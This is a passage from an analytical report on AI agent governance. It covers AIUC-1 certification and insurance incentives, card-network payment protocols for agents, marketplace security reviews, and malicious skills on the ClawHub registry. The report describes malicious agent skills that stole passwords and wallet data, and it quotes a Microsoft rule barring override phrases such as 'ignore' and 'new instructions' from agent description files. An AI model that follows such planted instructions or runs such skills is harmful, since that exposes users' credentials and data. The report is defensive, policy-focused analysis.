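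ElevenLabs bought the first policy in February 2026. It covers financial losses from invented facts, data leaks and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest (2026). *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a company profile for job-seekers, gives a longer list of what AIUC's insurance covers in general, including defamatory outputs, intellectual-property problems and faulty tool use. Of these risks, faulty tool use would matter most to a retailer with a refund agent.

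The policy's payout limit and exclusions could matter as much as its list of risks. Mindgard describes the insurance in some detail but doesn't give the limit or the exclusions. A policy that pays up to $100,000 offers little protection against a $2 million loss, and an exclusion for untested model changes could remove cover when the retailer most needs it. Neely advises directors to ask AI vendors who underwrites them and what the policy excludes.

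AIUC probably does not pay the claims. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but works on behalf of one, and that Beazley is a partner. AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and commits the insurer to each policy. The insurer issues the policy and pays any claims. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may get a further contingent commission if claims stay low. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, which is consistent with Mindgard's account because Beazley manages underwriting syndicates there.

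These reports are second-hand, and the contract between AIUC and its insurer could contain other terms. Still, the arrangement is common for startups that sell insurance without the capital to back it. Under it, AIUC has some money at stake when an insured agent fails, but much less than the insurer does.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Critics object that the same company, AIUC, writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most important question about the scheme and compares it with issuer-pays credit ratings. TBPN Digest lists Moody's ratings among the models for AIUC's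 standard.

Zeltser also raises two more familiar concerns, about scope and the choice of auditor. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. Tallis could certify the version that answers questions about refunds and leave out the version that sends money. The vendor also picks its auditor, a weakness AIUC-1 shares with SOC 2, at least for the work that auditors do.

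AIUC largely agrees about scope. In its filing, it accepts that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up an agent properly. It proposes definitions of an agent and of the larger system around it, and lists what an assessment may need to cover, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and points where a human must approve an action. AIUC could print these details on every certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for them, because a vague scope such as "the agent" probably won't match what the buyer uses.

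He also advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind the safety and society domains, where he says documents alone can satisfy a requirement. The July text supports this more clearly for society, where a vendor can meet both requirements by documenting its safeguards, than for safety, which now includes three requirements for quarterly tests by outsiders.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained this in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host invested in the company. He argued that insurers pay for failures if requirements are too lax, but nobody will buy the insurance if requirements are too onerous or have little to do with real risks. An insurer should therefore want requirements that prevent claims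 at a reasonable cost.

Kvist cited encouraging precedents. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin set up a fire insurance company in Philadelphia that wrote rules for buildings and sent inspectors to enforce them. Around 1900 insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products that might start fires. In both cases the companies that paid fire claims also paid for the inspections. AIUC's arrangement differs because the vendor pays for certification and a separate insurer pays the claims.

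This difference weakens the founders' reply. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance because insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments. By that argument, Beazley, if it is the insurer, has a strong reason to care about the quality of AIUC's tests, while AIUC has a weaker one.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest in outside assurance and had therefore kept its recommendations vendor-neutral. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create false confidence across many firms at once. Its statement of interest would have given regulators a fuller picture if it had also mentioned income from insurance.

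### How far a loss would reach AIUC

The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on the terms of its commission. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tallis pays AIUC $20,000 for certification and $50,000 for a policy with a $1 million limit. AIUC keeps $10,000 of the premium and passes the rest to the insurer. AIUC also earns a $500,000 bonus each year if none of its policies produces a large claim. Tallis's agent is weak and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million claim during the year.

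The insurer can expect to lose $10,000 on Tallis, because it receives $40,000 and claims cost an average of $50,000. It would want AIUC to turn Tallis away. But AIUC earns $30,000 from Tallis and risks an average of only $25,000 of its bonus, so it does better by accepting the weak agent. If the bonus were $100,000, the average loss would be only $5,000.

A different contract could reverse this. If AIUC had to pay a fifth of every claim as well as losing its $500,000 bonus, the weak agent would cost it an average of $35,000, which is more than it earns from Tallis. The founders' argument would then be much stronger. Publishing how much of each claim AIUC pays would let buyers judge that argument.

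Tallis can also buy the certificate without the insurance, since AIUC sells them separately. Neither AIUC nor its insurer would then have to pay claims on Tallis's agent. AIUC would still risk its reputation, but that risk did not keep corporate bond ratings informative as competition among rating agencies grew, so the critics' comparison fits uninsured agents well.

Many losses would never become claims. Dattani said smaller companies were losing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to AI failures, and that companies were often writing off small losses that insurers might never see. A refund agent could do harm for a long time without leading to a claim. If it wrongly refused $30 refunds to 10,000 shoppers, they would lose $300,000 in total, but few would sue over $30, and the retailer might even save money.

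Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to be strict about catastrophic misuse, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, however large the loss. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, accepted that the market may be unable to insure against the largest risks from AI. The July text also lets vendors rely on documented safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

The insurer's power to end the partnership may be a better check than the bonus. If claims turned out higher than AIUC's tests suggested, the insurer could raise its prices, demand stricter tests or leave, and its departure would threaten AIUC's whole insurance business. However, serious failures may be too rare for the insurer to notice a problem quickly. Dattani described AIUC's test results as data that insurers can feed directly into their pricing. An insurer that relies on those results is trusting a company that earns a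 commission on every policy. The insurer could protect itself by having another laboratory repeat a sample of the tests, which would also help buyers who have no insurance.

### Crosswalks, a public registry and new auditors

AIUC has tried to spread its standard by linking it to organisations that buyers already know. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 maps to two catalogues of threats, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's top ten risks for agents. These mappings make it easier to notice when the standard omits a known attack, but they don't show how well an agent resists attacks.

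A crosswalk can also make a certificate look more complete than it is. AIUC's filing lists AIUC-1 controls that could serve as evidence for each of the Financial Stability Board's twelve practices. Under human oversight, the optional or supplemental controls are review of risky outputs, ways to intervene, human-review procedures and human approval for sensitive tools. The only other item is a record of what the agent did. Tallis could hold a certificate with very little human oversight, even though the crosswalk covers the subject.

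The Cloud Security Alliance lists AIUC-1 certificates in STAR, its public registry. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* describes the standard as covering a specific AI system or product. According to Schellman, the association also helped to develop AIUC-1, so it is not independent of the standard. For now, the registry mainly makes certified vendors easier to find. But Edelman used a public list to test whether TRUSTe's seal meant anything, and researchers could do the same for AIUC-1 once the registry includes enough agents. They would need the tested version and scope of each agent, and ideally a record of failed retests.

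BSI audits the vendor's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Three national accreditation bodies recognise it as a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, but that recognition doesn't cover AIUC-1, because AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. BSI may be careful because it has an established reputation to protect. But each new auditor makes it easier for vendors to shop for a lenient one, unless AIUC assigns auditors at random, which it could do now that it has several.

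### The joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC's alliance with the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, could bring in far more customers. In October 2026 the two organisations launched an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

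Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 makes sense for buyers because AIUC-1 tests the agent's behaviour, which a SOC 2 report can leave out. A joint review could cover the agent and Tallis's other systems without making the company collect the same evidence twice. A retailer that already asks for SOC 2 could easily ask for AIUC-1 too.

The reviewers may be independent of Tallis, but AIUC still has an interest in selling certificates and insurance. Combining the two reviews doesn't remove that interest or fix the problem of vendors choosing their own SOC 2 auditors.

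The AICPA could add scrutiny by extending its peer reviews to the auditor's part of an AIUC-1 certification. Someone with no stake in AIUC's sales would still need to repeat its attack tests. Without these checks, the alliance mostly gives AIUC-1 more reach.

That reach could help AIUC-1 become the certificate that every large buyer requests before a rival can grow. Mindgard expects competition, most likely from NIST and possibly from ISO or OWASP. If most buyers settle on AIUC-1 first, AIUC will have less reason to loosen or tighten its rules, and dissatisfied buyers will have fewer alternatives.

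## Payment rules for agents from card networks and Google

Visa and Mastercard can write security rules into the contracts that let a shop take cards, and have done so for more than twenty years, whereas AIUC has to persuade buyers to ask for its certificate. By the early 2000s Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had a security programme for businesses that handled card numbers. A shop that accepted all five cards had to satisfy overlapping rules for the same computers. In December 2004 the networks adopted a shared set of rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they founded a joint council to maintain it.

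The networks gave up little by merging their security rules. Most shops wanted to accept both Visa and Mastercard, so neither network could win them over with softer rules. Thieves who broke into a shop's computers could steal data from every brand of card, so weak security hurt all the networks.

The council writes the standard but leaves penalties to the card networks. Each network requires compliance from the banks that process shops' payments, and those banks require it from the shops. If a shop falls short, the network charges the bank, which passes the charge on to the shop. After intruders broke into the retailer Genesco's systems in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13 million. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa.

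PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. PCI DSS has all of these, but the way compliance is checked has familiar weaknesses. Large merchants usually choose and pay their own assessor, and most small ones fill in a questionnaire. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that among those it checked between annual assessments, 55% met every requirement in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. Many companies therefore let their controls lapse after the assessor left.

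The payment processor Heartland and the retailer Target had both passed PCI DSS assessments less than a year before intruders breached them. Verizon has said it never found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators who search a breached company for lapses will usually find one, and by Verizon's count many companies without a known breach would also have failed. Nearly every business that takes cards has to follow PCI DSS, so researchers have no good comparison group for measuring its effect.

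### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong jacket

PCI DSS protects card data from thieves, but an agent can cause a loss with a valid card even when nothing has been stolen. Suppose Tallis also builds a shopping agent, and a customer, Nadia, asks it to buy a waterproof jacket for at most $150 from either of two shops. While she is at work, the agent pays one of the shops $140 for a jacket that keeps out only light rain.

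Nadia's bank can see the $140 but may have no record of what she asked for. Bankers discussed this gap at a November conference, which PYMNTS covered in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Nadia authorised the agent to spend, but Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend does not authorise it to judge.

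In the US, who bears the loss depends partly on the type of card. A credit-card customer can dispute a charge for goods that a shop did not deliver as agreed, which gives a customer who dislikes the agent's choice a reason to describe the problem that way. If the dispute succeeds, the bank credits the customer and the shop bears the loss in practice, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Large shops can use contracts to make the agent's platform cover such losses, but small shops seldom have the bargaining power.

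Debit cards offer less protection. Under US rules on electronic payments, a customer who gives an agent their credentials generally counts as having consented, even if the agent exceeds its instructions (TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*). Regulators wrote this rule with family members and co-workers in mind, so it is less clear how it applies to software.

If Nadia says she never authorised the purchase, her bank usually refunds her first. The bank can then recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, the networks' procedure for reversing a payment, unless the shop can prove that she authorised it. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a shop could prove this when an agent made the purchase. Most of the new protocols are meant to provide that proof.

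The networks' own rules are only starting to cover agents. Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does but set no dispute procedure for agents, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software. That rule cannot remove Nadia's rights under federal law. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that Mastercard's position has to be inferred from older rules. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*). Chargeflow found no network rule that makes the agent's platform liable, so Tallis, whose agent made the mistake, might pay nothing.

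### Where each protocol acts

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records Nadia's permission in signed files called mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. If she won't be present at the purchase, she approves "open" mandates that contain only limits. When the agent finds a jacket, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and presents them with the open ones. The shop checks the basket against her limits, and the wallet provider or card network checks the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code rather than a language model to make these checks.

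Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to produce a similar chain of evidence. The card provider vouches for a key on Nadia's device, she uses that key to sign her limits, and the agent signs the final purchase. Her permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature lasts about five minutes. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association known for developing passkeys to replace passwords. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, says AP2 coordinates permission and Verifiable Intent proves it. In practice they overlap, since both record limits and let others check a purchase against them.

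The agent then has to convince the shop that it isn't a malicious bot. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both have the agent sign its web requests. Both rely on the same method, Web Bot Auth, according to *Securing agentic commerce* by Lohe and Allen of the internet company Cloudflare. Each request carries a time limit and a code that works only once, so an attacker cannot copy and resend it. It also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The two networks began with separate directories of registered agents, so an agent may need to register twice.

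Two other protocols handle the basket and checkout. OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google backs the Universal Commerce Protocol, which can carry AP2's mandates. In the original OpenAI and Stripe design, the seller receives a payment token that works only for that seller and only up to a set amount.

| Design | Main step | What it does for Nadia | What it leaves open |
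|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Arrival at the shop | Helps the shop recognise a Visa-approved agent | Whether the agent chooses well |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Arrival at the shop | Does the same for Mastercard-registered agents | Whether the agent chooses well |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | Permission and payment | Enforces limits on price, payee and shop | Product details; who pays in a dispute |
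| AP2 (Google) | Permission, checkout and payment | Lets the shop and payment firms check her signed limits | Who pays in a dispute |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Checkout | Restricts the payment token to one seller and amount | Whether the purchase matches her wishes |

None of these designs would reliably have stopped the jacket purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) says that software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, while a product's name, brand, colour and size serve only as "informational context". The jacket cost less than $150 and came from an approved shop, so the purchase would pass. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but someone would have to define "waterproof" in a form a computer can check. Nadia could specify the exact jacket, but she would then have to do much of the shopping herself.

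The signed record would still help afterwards. The original version of AP2 distinguishes a wrong item that the user approved from one that the agent chose on its own. If Nadia had signed for this particular jacket, her signature would count against her. If she had signed only her limits, an investigator could compare them with the purchase. But the original version leaves liability to each payment network, and the current versions of AP2 and Verifiable Intent both exclude dispute resolution from their scope.

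The quality of the record also depends on who collected the signature. In the Verifiable Intent draft, Nadia signs with a key on her own device. AP2 also allows a shop to rely on a list of trusted agent providers, and one company may play every role, including running the screen where she consents. If Tallis runs both the agent and that screen, a misleading screen could produce a valid mandate for something Nadia didn't mean to approve.

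When a spending limit covers several purchases, a single shop may not be able to tell that it has been exceeded. If Nadia allows $300 a month for groceries, four purchases of $80 would each look reasonable to the shop but together exceed the limit. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* uses a similar case to explain a draft from EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body. The draft proposes shared "Intent Services" that would track what a customer has authorised across purchases. EMVCo (2026) published it on 1 September as a complement to designs such as Verifiable Intent. Comments are due by the end of the month, and no one has to adopt the draft yet.

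### The move to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. FIDO's Payments Technical Working Group, which has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is to develop both into common specifications. A new group on how agents prove their identity and authority has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

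Google released version 0.2 of AP2 the same day, adding support for purchases made when the user is absent (Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). FIDO's own specifications are still under development, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. In September, FIDO's chief executive was still urging the industry to establish open standards (World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

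The April contributions did not include Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Agent Pay, the Agentic Commerce Protocol or x402, a payment protocol backed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. OpenAI and Visa therefore help to lead FIDO's work while promoting their own designs elsewhere. That may be sensible where the designs cover different steps. Visa said at launch that its protocol should complement the Agentic Commerce Protocol and that it was working with Coinbase on compatibility with x402, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*.

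In October, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart, the AI company Sierra and others were developing yet another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International seem to be planning for that outcome, since they are trying to make different protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

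### Compatibility first, safety where it helps

The companies have strong reasons to agree on formats. An agent that can pay at only a few shops is of little use, and a small shop cannot afford to support a different system for every agent. In Simcoe and Watson's game, this means the coordination benefit is large compared with what each firm gains from its preferred technology. Kaushik gives a similar reason for FIDO's work, warning that without that work, protocols will represent consent and limits in different ways.

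Compatibility brings some safety. A shop can enforce Nadia's $150 limit only if its software can read the limit, and a common format lets every shop's software read it. Payment companies also need to reassure customers if they want agents to spend more. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

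Agreeing on who pays is harder because protecting one party from a loss shifts it to another. Visa says that purchases made without a human present need new liability frameworks. IETF's *PACT* (2026), an early proposal without formal standing, notes that related specifications cover recording actions and moving money but not "who owes whom, and how much, when the work is wrong".

Liability could determine how carefully companies use the shared format. The original AP2 document lets a shop ask the user to confirm a purchase when the instructions are unclear, and acknowledges that shops may weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. In an invented example, a shop earns $30 on each jacket and loses $100 on each successful dispute. Out of 100 agent orders, 5 are wrong and lead to disputes. Asking every customer to confirm prevents these mistakes, but 20 customers never reply.

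| Who bears the loss from a wrong order | Shop's profit without confirmation | Shop's profit with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | $2,350 | $2,400 |
| The customer | $3,000 | $2,400 |

The shop does slightly better by asking for confirmation if it has to pay for mistakes, but much better by not asking if the customer pays. It could follow the same protocol perfectly in either case. A race to the bottom could therefore occur within a common standard, with agents asking for broad permissions and shops skipping confirmation to avoid losing sales. Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, says its certification programmes check that products meet the specifications. Certification might not catch this problem, because a product could meet the specifications while inviting Nadia to sign an instruction as vague as "find me something good".

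### A neutral home and its largest members

Moving a protocol to an industry association gives competitors a reason to adopt it. Visa would be unwise to depend on a format that Mastercard could change on its own, and a shop might worry that Google would favour its own agents. At FIDO, rivals can review drafts and object to them. Google says the transfer keeps AP2 "platform-agnostic and community-led". FIDO also has a good record on adoption, since most modern devices support its passkeys.

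Google remains influential after the transfer. Nawrocki (2026) notes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the move helps keep Google deeply embedded in the field. Google wrote AP2, helped write Verifiable Intent, and has both a chair and a vice-chair in the authentication group. Having card networks chair the payments group could tilt the specifications towards cards and away from cheaper ways to pay. None of this shows that Google or the card networks have used their positions unfairly, and the work needs their expertise. But the announced chairs and vice-chairs include no consumer groups or small shops, which are the most likely to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong item. The Forest Stewardship Council, by contrast, gives social and environmental groups their own chambers.

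The card networks also keep their power outside FIDO. They control their directories of approved agents, much as browser makers control their lists of certificate authorities, and they write the dispute rules. They could make a weak specification safer by, for instance, refusing agents that don't get a signature from the customer's own device. According to Chargeflow, payments that go through a network's authenticated process can already shift fraud losses from the shop to the customer's bank, which gives shops a reason to use the networks' systems. A similar rule could make an agent's platform pay when its agent breaks a signed limit. That would give Tallis a reason to build a more careful agent, but if only one network adopted the rule, agent companies might steer purchases to its rival's cards.

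## Security reviews run by agent marketplaces

Operators of business software marketplaces have power similar to the card networks' because they decide which agents their customers can find and install. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, relaunched its marketplace, AgentExchange, in 2026 with more than 13,000 apps, agents and integrations. Wall (2026), in *AgentExchange*, reports that one vendor earned $2 million there within nine months and that 80% of the vendor's customers discovered it inside Salesforce's products. Wall has an advisory relationship with Salesforce and chose a success story, but the example shows how valuable a listing can be. To sell its refund agent on AgentExchange, Tallis would have to pass Salesforce's review. Microsoft and Google have separate review processes.

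### What the operators test

According to Salesforce's *Security Policy Requirements*, customers cannot install an agent from its AgentExchange listing until the agent passes a security review. Tallis would run the required scans itself and then give Salesforce a working test copy. Salesforce's security team would spend three to four weeks looking for vulnerabilities. Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* describes the review as a "black-box, time-limited process" that can miss some kinds of problem at first.

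Tallis could later list an upgraded version without repeating the full review. Salesforce's *Periodic Security Re-Reviews on AgentExchange* explains that the company chooses which products to re-review based on their risk and the time since listing. A significant change makes a re-review likely. If a product fails the re-review, the vendor typically has 60 days to fix it, and Salesforce removes the listing only in extreme cases.

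Microsoft has listing rules for every vendor and an optional badge, Microsoft 365 Certification. The rules are dated August 2024 but now cover agent technology that came later (Microsoft, 2024). Agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, must pass "Responsible AI" checks. Their publishers must also complete a self-assessment, which Microsoft says usually takes an hour or less. In its separate store for security products, Microsoft requires software packages to pass scans that can cover malware and weaknesses specific to agents.

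The badge also requires analysts to examine a sample of the vendor's systems and records and to check whether the agent asks for more access than it needs. Every year, an independent company must carry out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

Google's public description focuses on compatibility. *Scaling AI agents with Google Cloud Marketplace and Gemini Enterprise* (Sinha and Schulz, 2025) advertises thousands of "pre-vetted" agents. It describes validation that an agent works with Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product, and with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents communicate. It also mentions a badge for performance and quality but describes no security tests.

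| | Microsoft listing | Microsoft 365 Certification | Salesforce AgentExchange | Google Cloud Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | Functions and Responsible AI rules; security scans in some cases | Security, privacy and access to data | Security vulnerabilities | Compatibility with A2A and Gemini Enterprise |
| Tester | Microsoft | Claranet, an outside assessor; an independent firm for the penetration test | Salesforce's security team | Google, through a partner programme |
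| Repeat tests | Ongoing checks of some agents | Every year | Depends on risk and time since listing | Unclear |
| Cost to the vendor | Unclear | Fixed price agreed with Claranet | $999 per attempt; nothing for free products | Unclear |
| Liability disclaimed | Unclear; vendors write their own terms of use | Unclear | Any guarantee of quality or security | Unclear |

Under Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023), customers are responsible for evaluating a product's quality and security, even after Salesforce has reviewed it.

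These reviews could find a security flaw that exposes shoppers' data, but a retailer would not necessarily learn from them how often Tallis's agent pays out on a forged receipt. For the Responsible AI part of Microsoft's badge, analysts review the vendor's answers and a file that describes the app. Colon (2026), in *Securing AI apps and agents on Microsoft Marketplace*, advises vendors to watch for abnormal behaviour and build in a way to pause an agent. This is Microsoft's design guidance, and vendors don't have to pass a test on it.

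### Who pays for the review

Salesforce has changed its fees in a way that rewards preparation. It used to charge $2,550 for a paid product's first review, plus $150 a year, which covered later re-reviews and a limited number of retests. Under Salesforce's *AppExchange Security Review Fees*, each attempt instead costs $999, a figure still given by Tekunda, which prepares products for the review. A vendor that passes first time now pays $999 instead of $2,700 in its first year, while one that needs three attempts pays $2,997. Vendors don't pay if they only need to show that a reported problem was a false alarm, according to Salesforce's *AgentExchange Security Review Stages*. However, re-reviews also cost $999, so a vendor has less reason to ask for one voluntarily.

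The cost of Microsoft's badge appears to have moved to vendors. Microsoft once covered the entire audit and later continued to invite vendors to join the programme for free. Claranet's *Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification* now describes a paid engagement of 6.5 days. Microsoft's documentation still lists up to 12 days of free penetration testing for vendors that don't already do it, while Claranet lists testing as an extra charged by the day.

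Claranet also sells advice on meeting the requirements, so it has an interest in a vendor's success. But Microsoft appointed Claranet as its assessor, and Tallis apparently can't switch to a more lenient one. Claranet would lose far more if Microsoft ended the appointment than if it lost Tallis as a customer. The arrangement is therefore less vulnerable to forum shopping than a SOC 2 audit, even though the vendor pays in both cases.

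### Protecting users and tying vendors to the platform

Some of the rules clearly protect users. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* would require Tallis's agent to verify a shopper's identity before looking up an order, and would then limit it to that shopper's records. The agent would also have to ask the user to confirm before it changed any data. This confirmation rule prevents accidents but does little to protect the retailer from fraud, because the user here is the shopper, and a shopper making a false claim would confirm the refund.

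Microsoft requires agents to ask permission before they call outside servers, and to encrypt those calls. The file that describes an agent cannot contain hidden characters or phrases such as "ignore" and "new instructions", which could manipulate the underlying model.

Other rules mainly serve the platform. To sell a cloud product through the portal for Azure, Microsoft's hosting service, a vendor has to run it mainly on Azure. If some supporting parts run elsewhere, the Azure part must be the one whose use grows fastest as customers use the product more. This rule has no obvious security purpose, but it means Microsoft's hosting revenue grows with the vendor's sales. A product hosted elsewhere can still be listed, but not sold, through the portal if it works with a Microsoft product and accepts Microsoft's login system. The vendor cannot use the listing to advertise that the product is also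 available on another cloud marketplace.

A few marketplace rules both protect customers and benefit the company that runs the marketplace. Salesforce bans custom actions from connecting to outside language-model services, such as OpenAI's and Google's, and tells vendors to use Salesforce's own tools instead. The ban may keep customers' data out of systems they haven't approved, but it also brings Salesforce more business. An agent that a vendor adapts for Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, must be visible to that system. This helps a customer's IT staff monitor the agent, but only if they use Microsoft's software.

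A vendor that sells on all three marketplaces may have to maintain three versions of its agent. Each would need its own tests, because a different model or login system can change how an agent fails.

### Little credit for outside certificates

There is no sign that Microsoft, Salesforce or Google accepts an outside certificate in place of its own review. Microsoft comes closest. Its badge process accepts evidence from ISO 27001, SOC 2, PCI DSS and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services, but still requires a separate assessment. The vendor must show that the outside audit covered the same systems and the relevant controls. A SOC 2 report must also be Type II and issued in the last 15 months. These conditions guard against the narrow scopes that SOC 2 allows, though they would not reveal invented test results.

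Salesforce recommends that vendors share SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports with customers, but it doesn't offer to waive its review for vendors that have them.

Microsoft does not include AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 among the four frameworks it accepts as evidence, so holding either AI certificate would not reduce Tallis's work there. In the earlier worked example, a gatekeeper helped the strict certificate by admitting only vendors that held it. None of these marketplaces requires vendors to hold a certificate for an outside agent standard.

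### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, by contrast, is an open registry for OpenClaw, a free AI agent that became popular in early 2026. It distributes "skills", sets of instructions, often with code, that let an agent do new tasks. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishers needed only one file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified their identities. *SoK: Agentic Skills*, a 2026 survey of such add-ons, notes that the registry at first had no automated scanning and no signatures to show where a skill came from.

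In late January the security firm Koi Security began auditing all 2,857 skills then available. It found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%, and 335 of these seemed to belong to one campaign, SC Media reported. By 5 February a further analysis had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to a single account. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed were malicious. These figures come from different samples and dates, so they don't show whether the problem was growing.

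The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated download counts and ratings to appear higher in the listings. Skills ran with all of the agent's permissions, so once a user installed a malicious one, it could steal saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys to other services.

Within days, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink's *open claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to scan published skills and rescan them daily. VirusTotal compares each skill's digital fingerprint with known malware and uses a language model to assess what the skill would do. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

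Names remained a weakness on ClawHub, where outside publishers used official-looking ones in June, according to Underhill (2026), *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief, reports 23 such skills and no evidence of malicious code. It adds that ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June and had removed the skills by 19 June.

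The changes did not solve the malware problem. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported on 25 June that researchers had found more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Mac computers. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of visible skills in the registry nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of the year. Three security scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked (23,702 of 61,990).

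The three scanners disagree too much for ClawHub to simply follow them. Removing every skill that any one of them flagged could take down thousands of harmless ones, while waiting for all three to agree would probably leave some dangerous ones online. These findings don't show whether the share of malicious skills has fallen since February. Scanning may have stopped many crude attacks while more careful ones got through.

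An add-on can also become dangerous after it passes a check. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though attackers can inflate such numbers. Daily rescans are a sensible response. Salesforce's practice of letting approved products upgrade without a full review looks riskier, but its vendors have to join a partner programme and have a business to lose, whereas ClawHub's attackers could abandon an account and lose almost nothing.

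ClawHub's experience is good evidence that an open registry needs some vetting, since even an identity check would have made the campaign harder to carry out. It is much weaker evidence on whether Salesforce's or Microsoft's reviews are strict enough. Those reviews may keep out obvious malware but still admit an honest vendor's agent that makes expensive mistakes.

### When the seller is also the reviewer

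A marketplace wants customers to trust its agents, but it also wants plenty of agents to sell. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns $10,000 a year from each agent, and that a stricter test would exclude 20 agents, two of which would cause serious incidents if listed. The test would cost the marketplace $200,000 in lost revenue. If each incident drives away $60,000 of business, the marketplace does better by listing all 20. If customers blame the marketplace more and each incident costs it $150,000, it does better with the stricter test. A badge probably raises the cost of an incident, because customers may remember who awarded the badge, while a disclaimer like Salesforce's may lower that cost.

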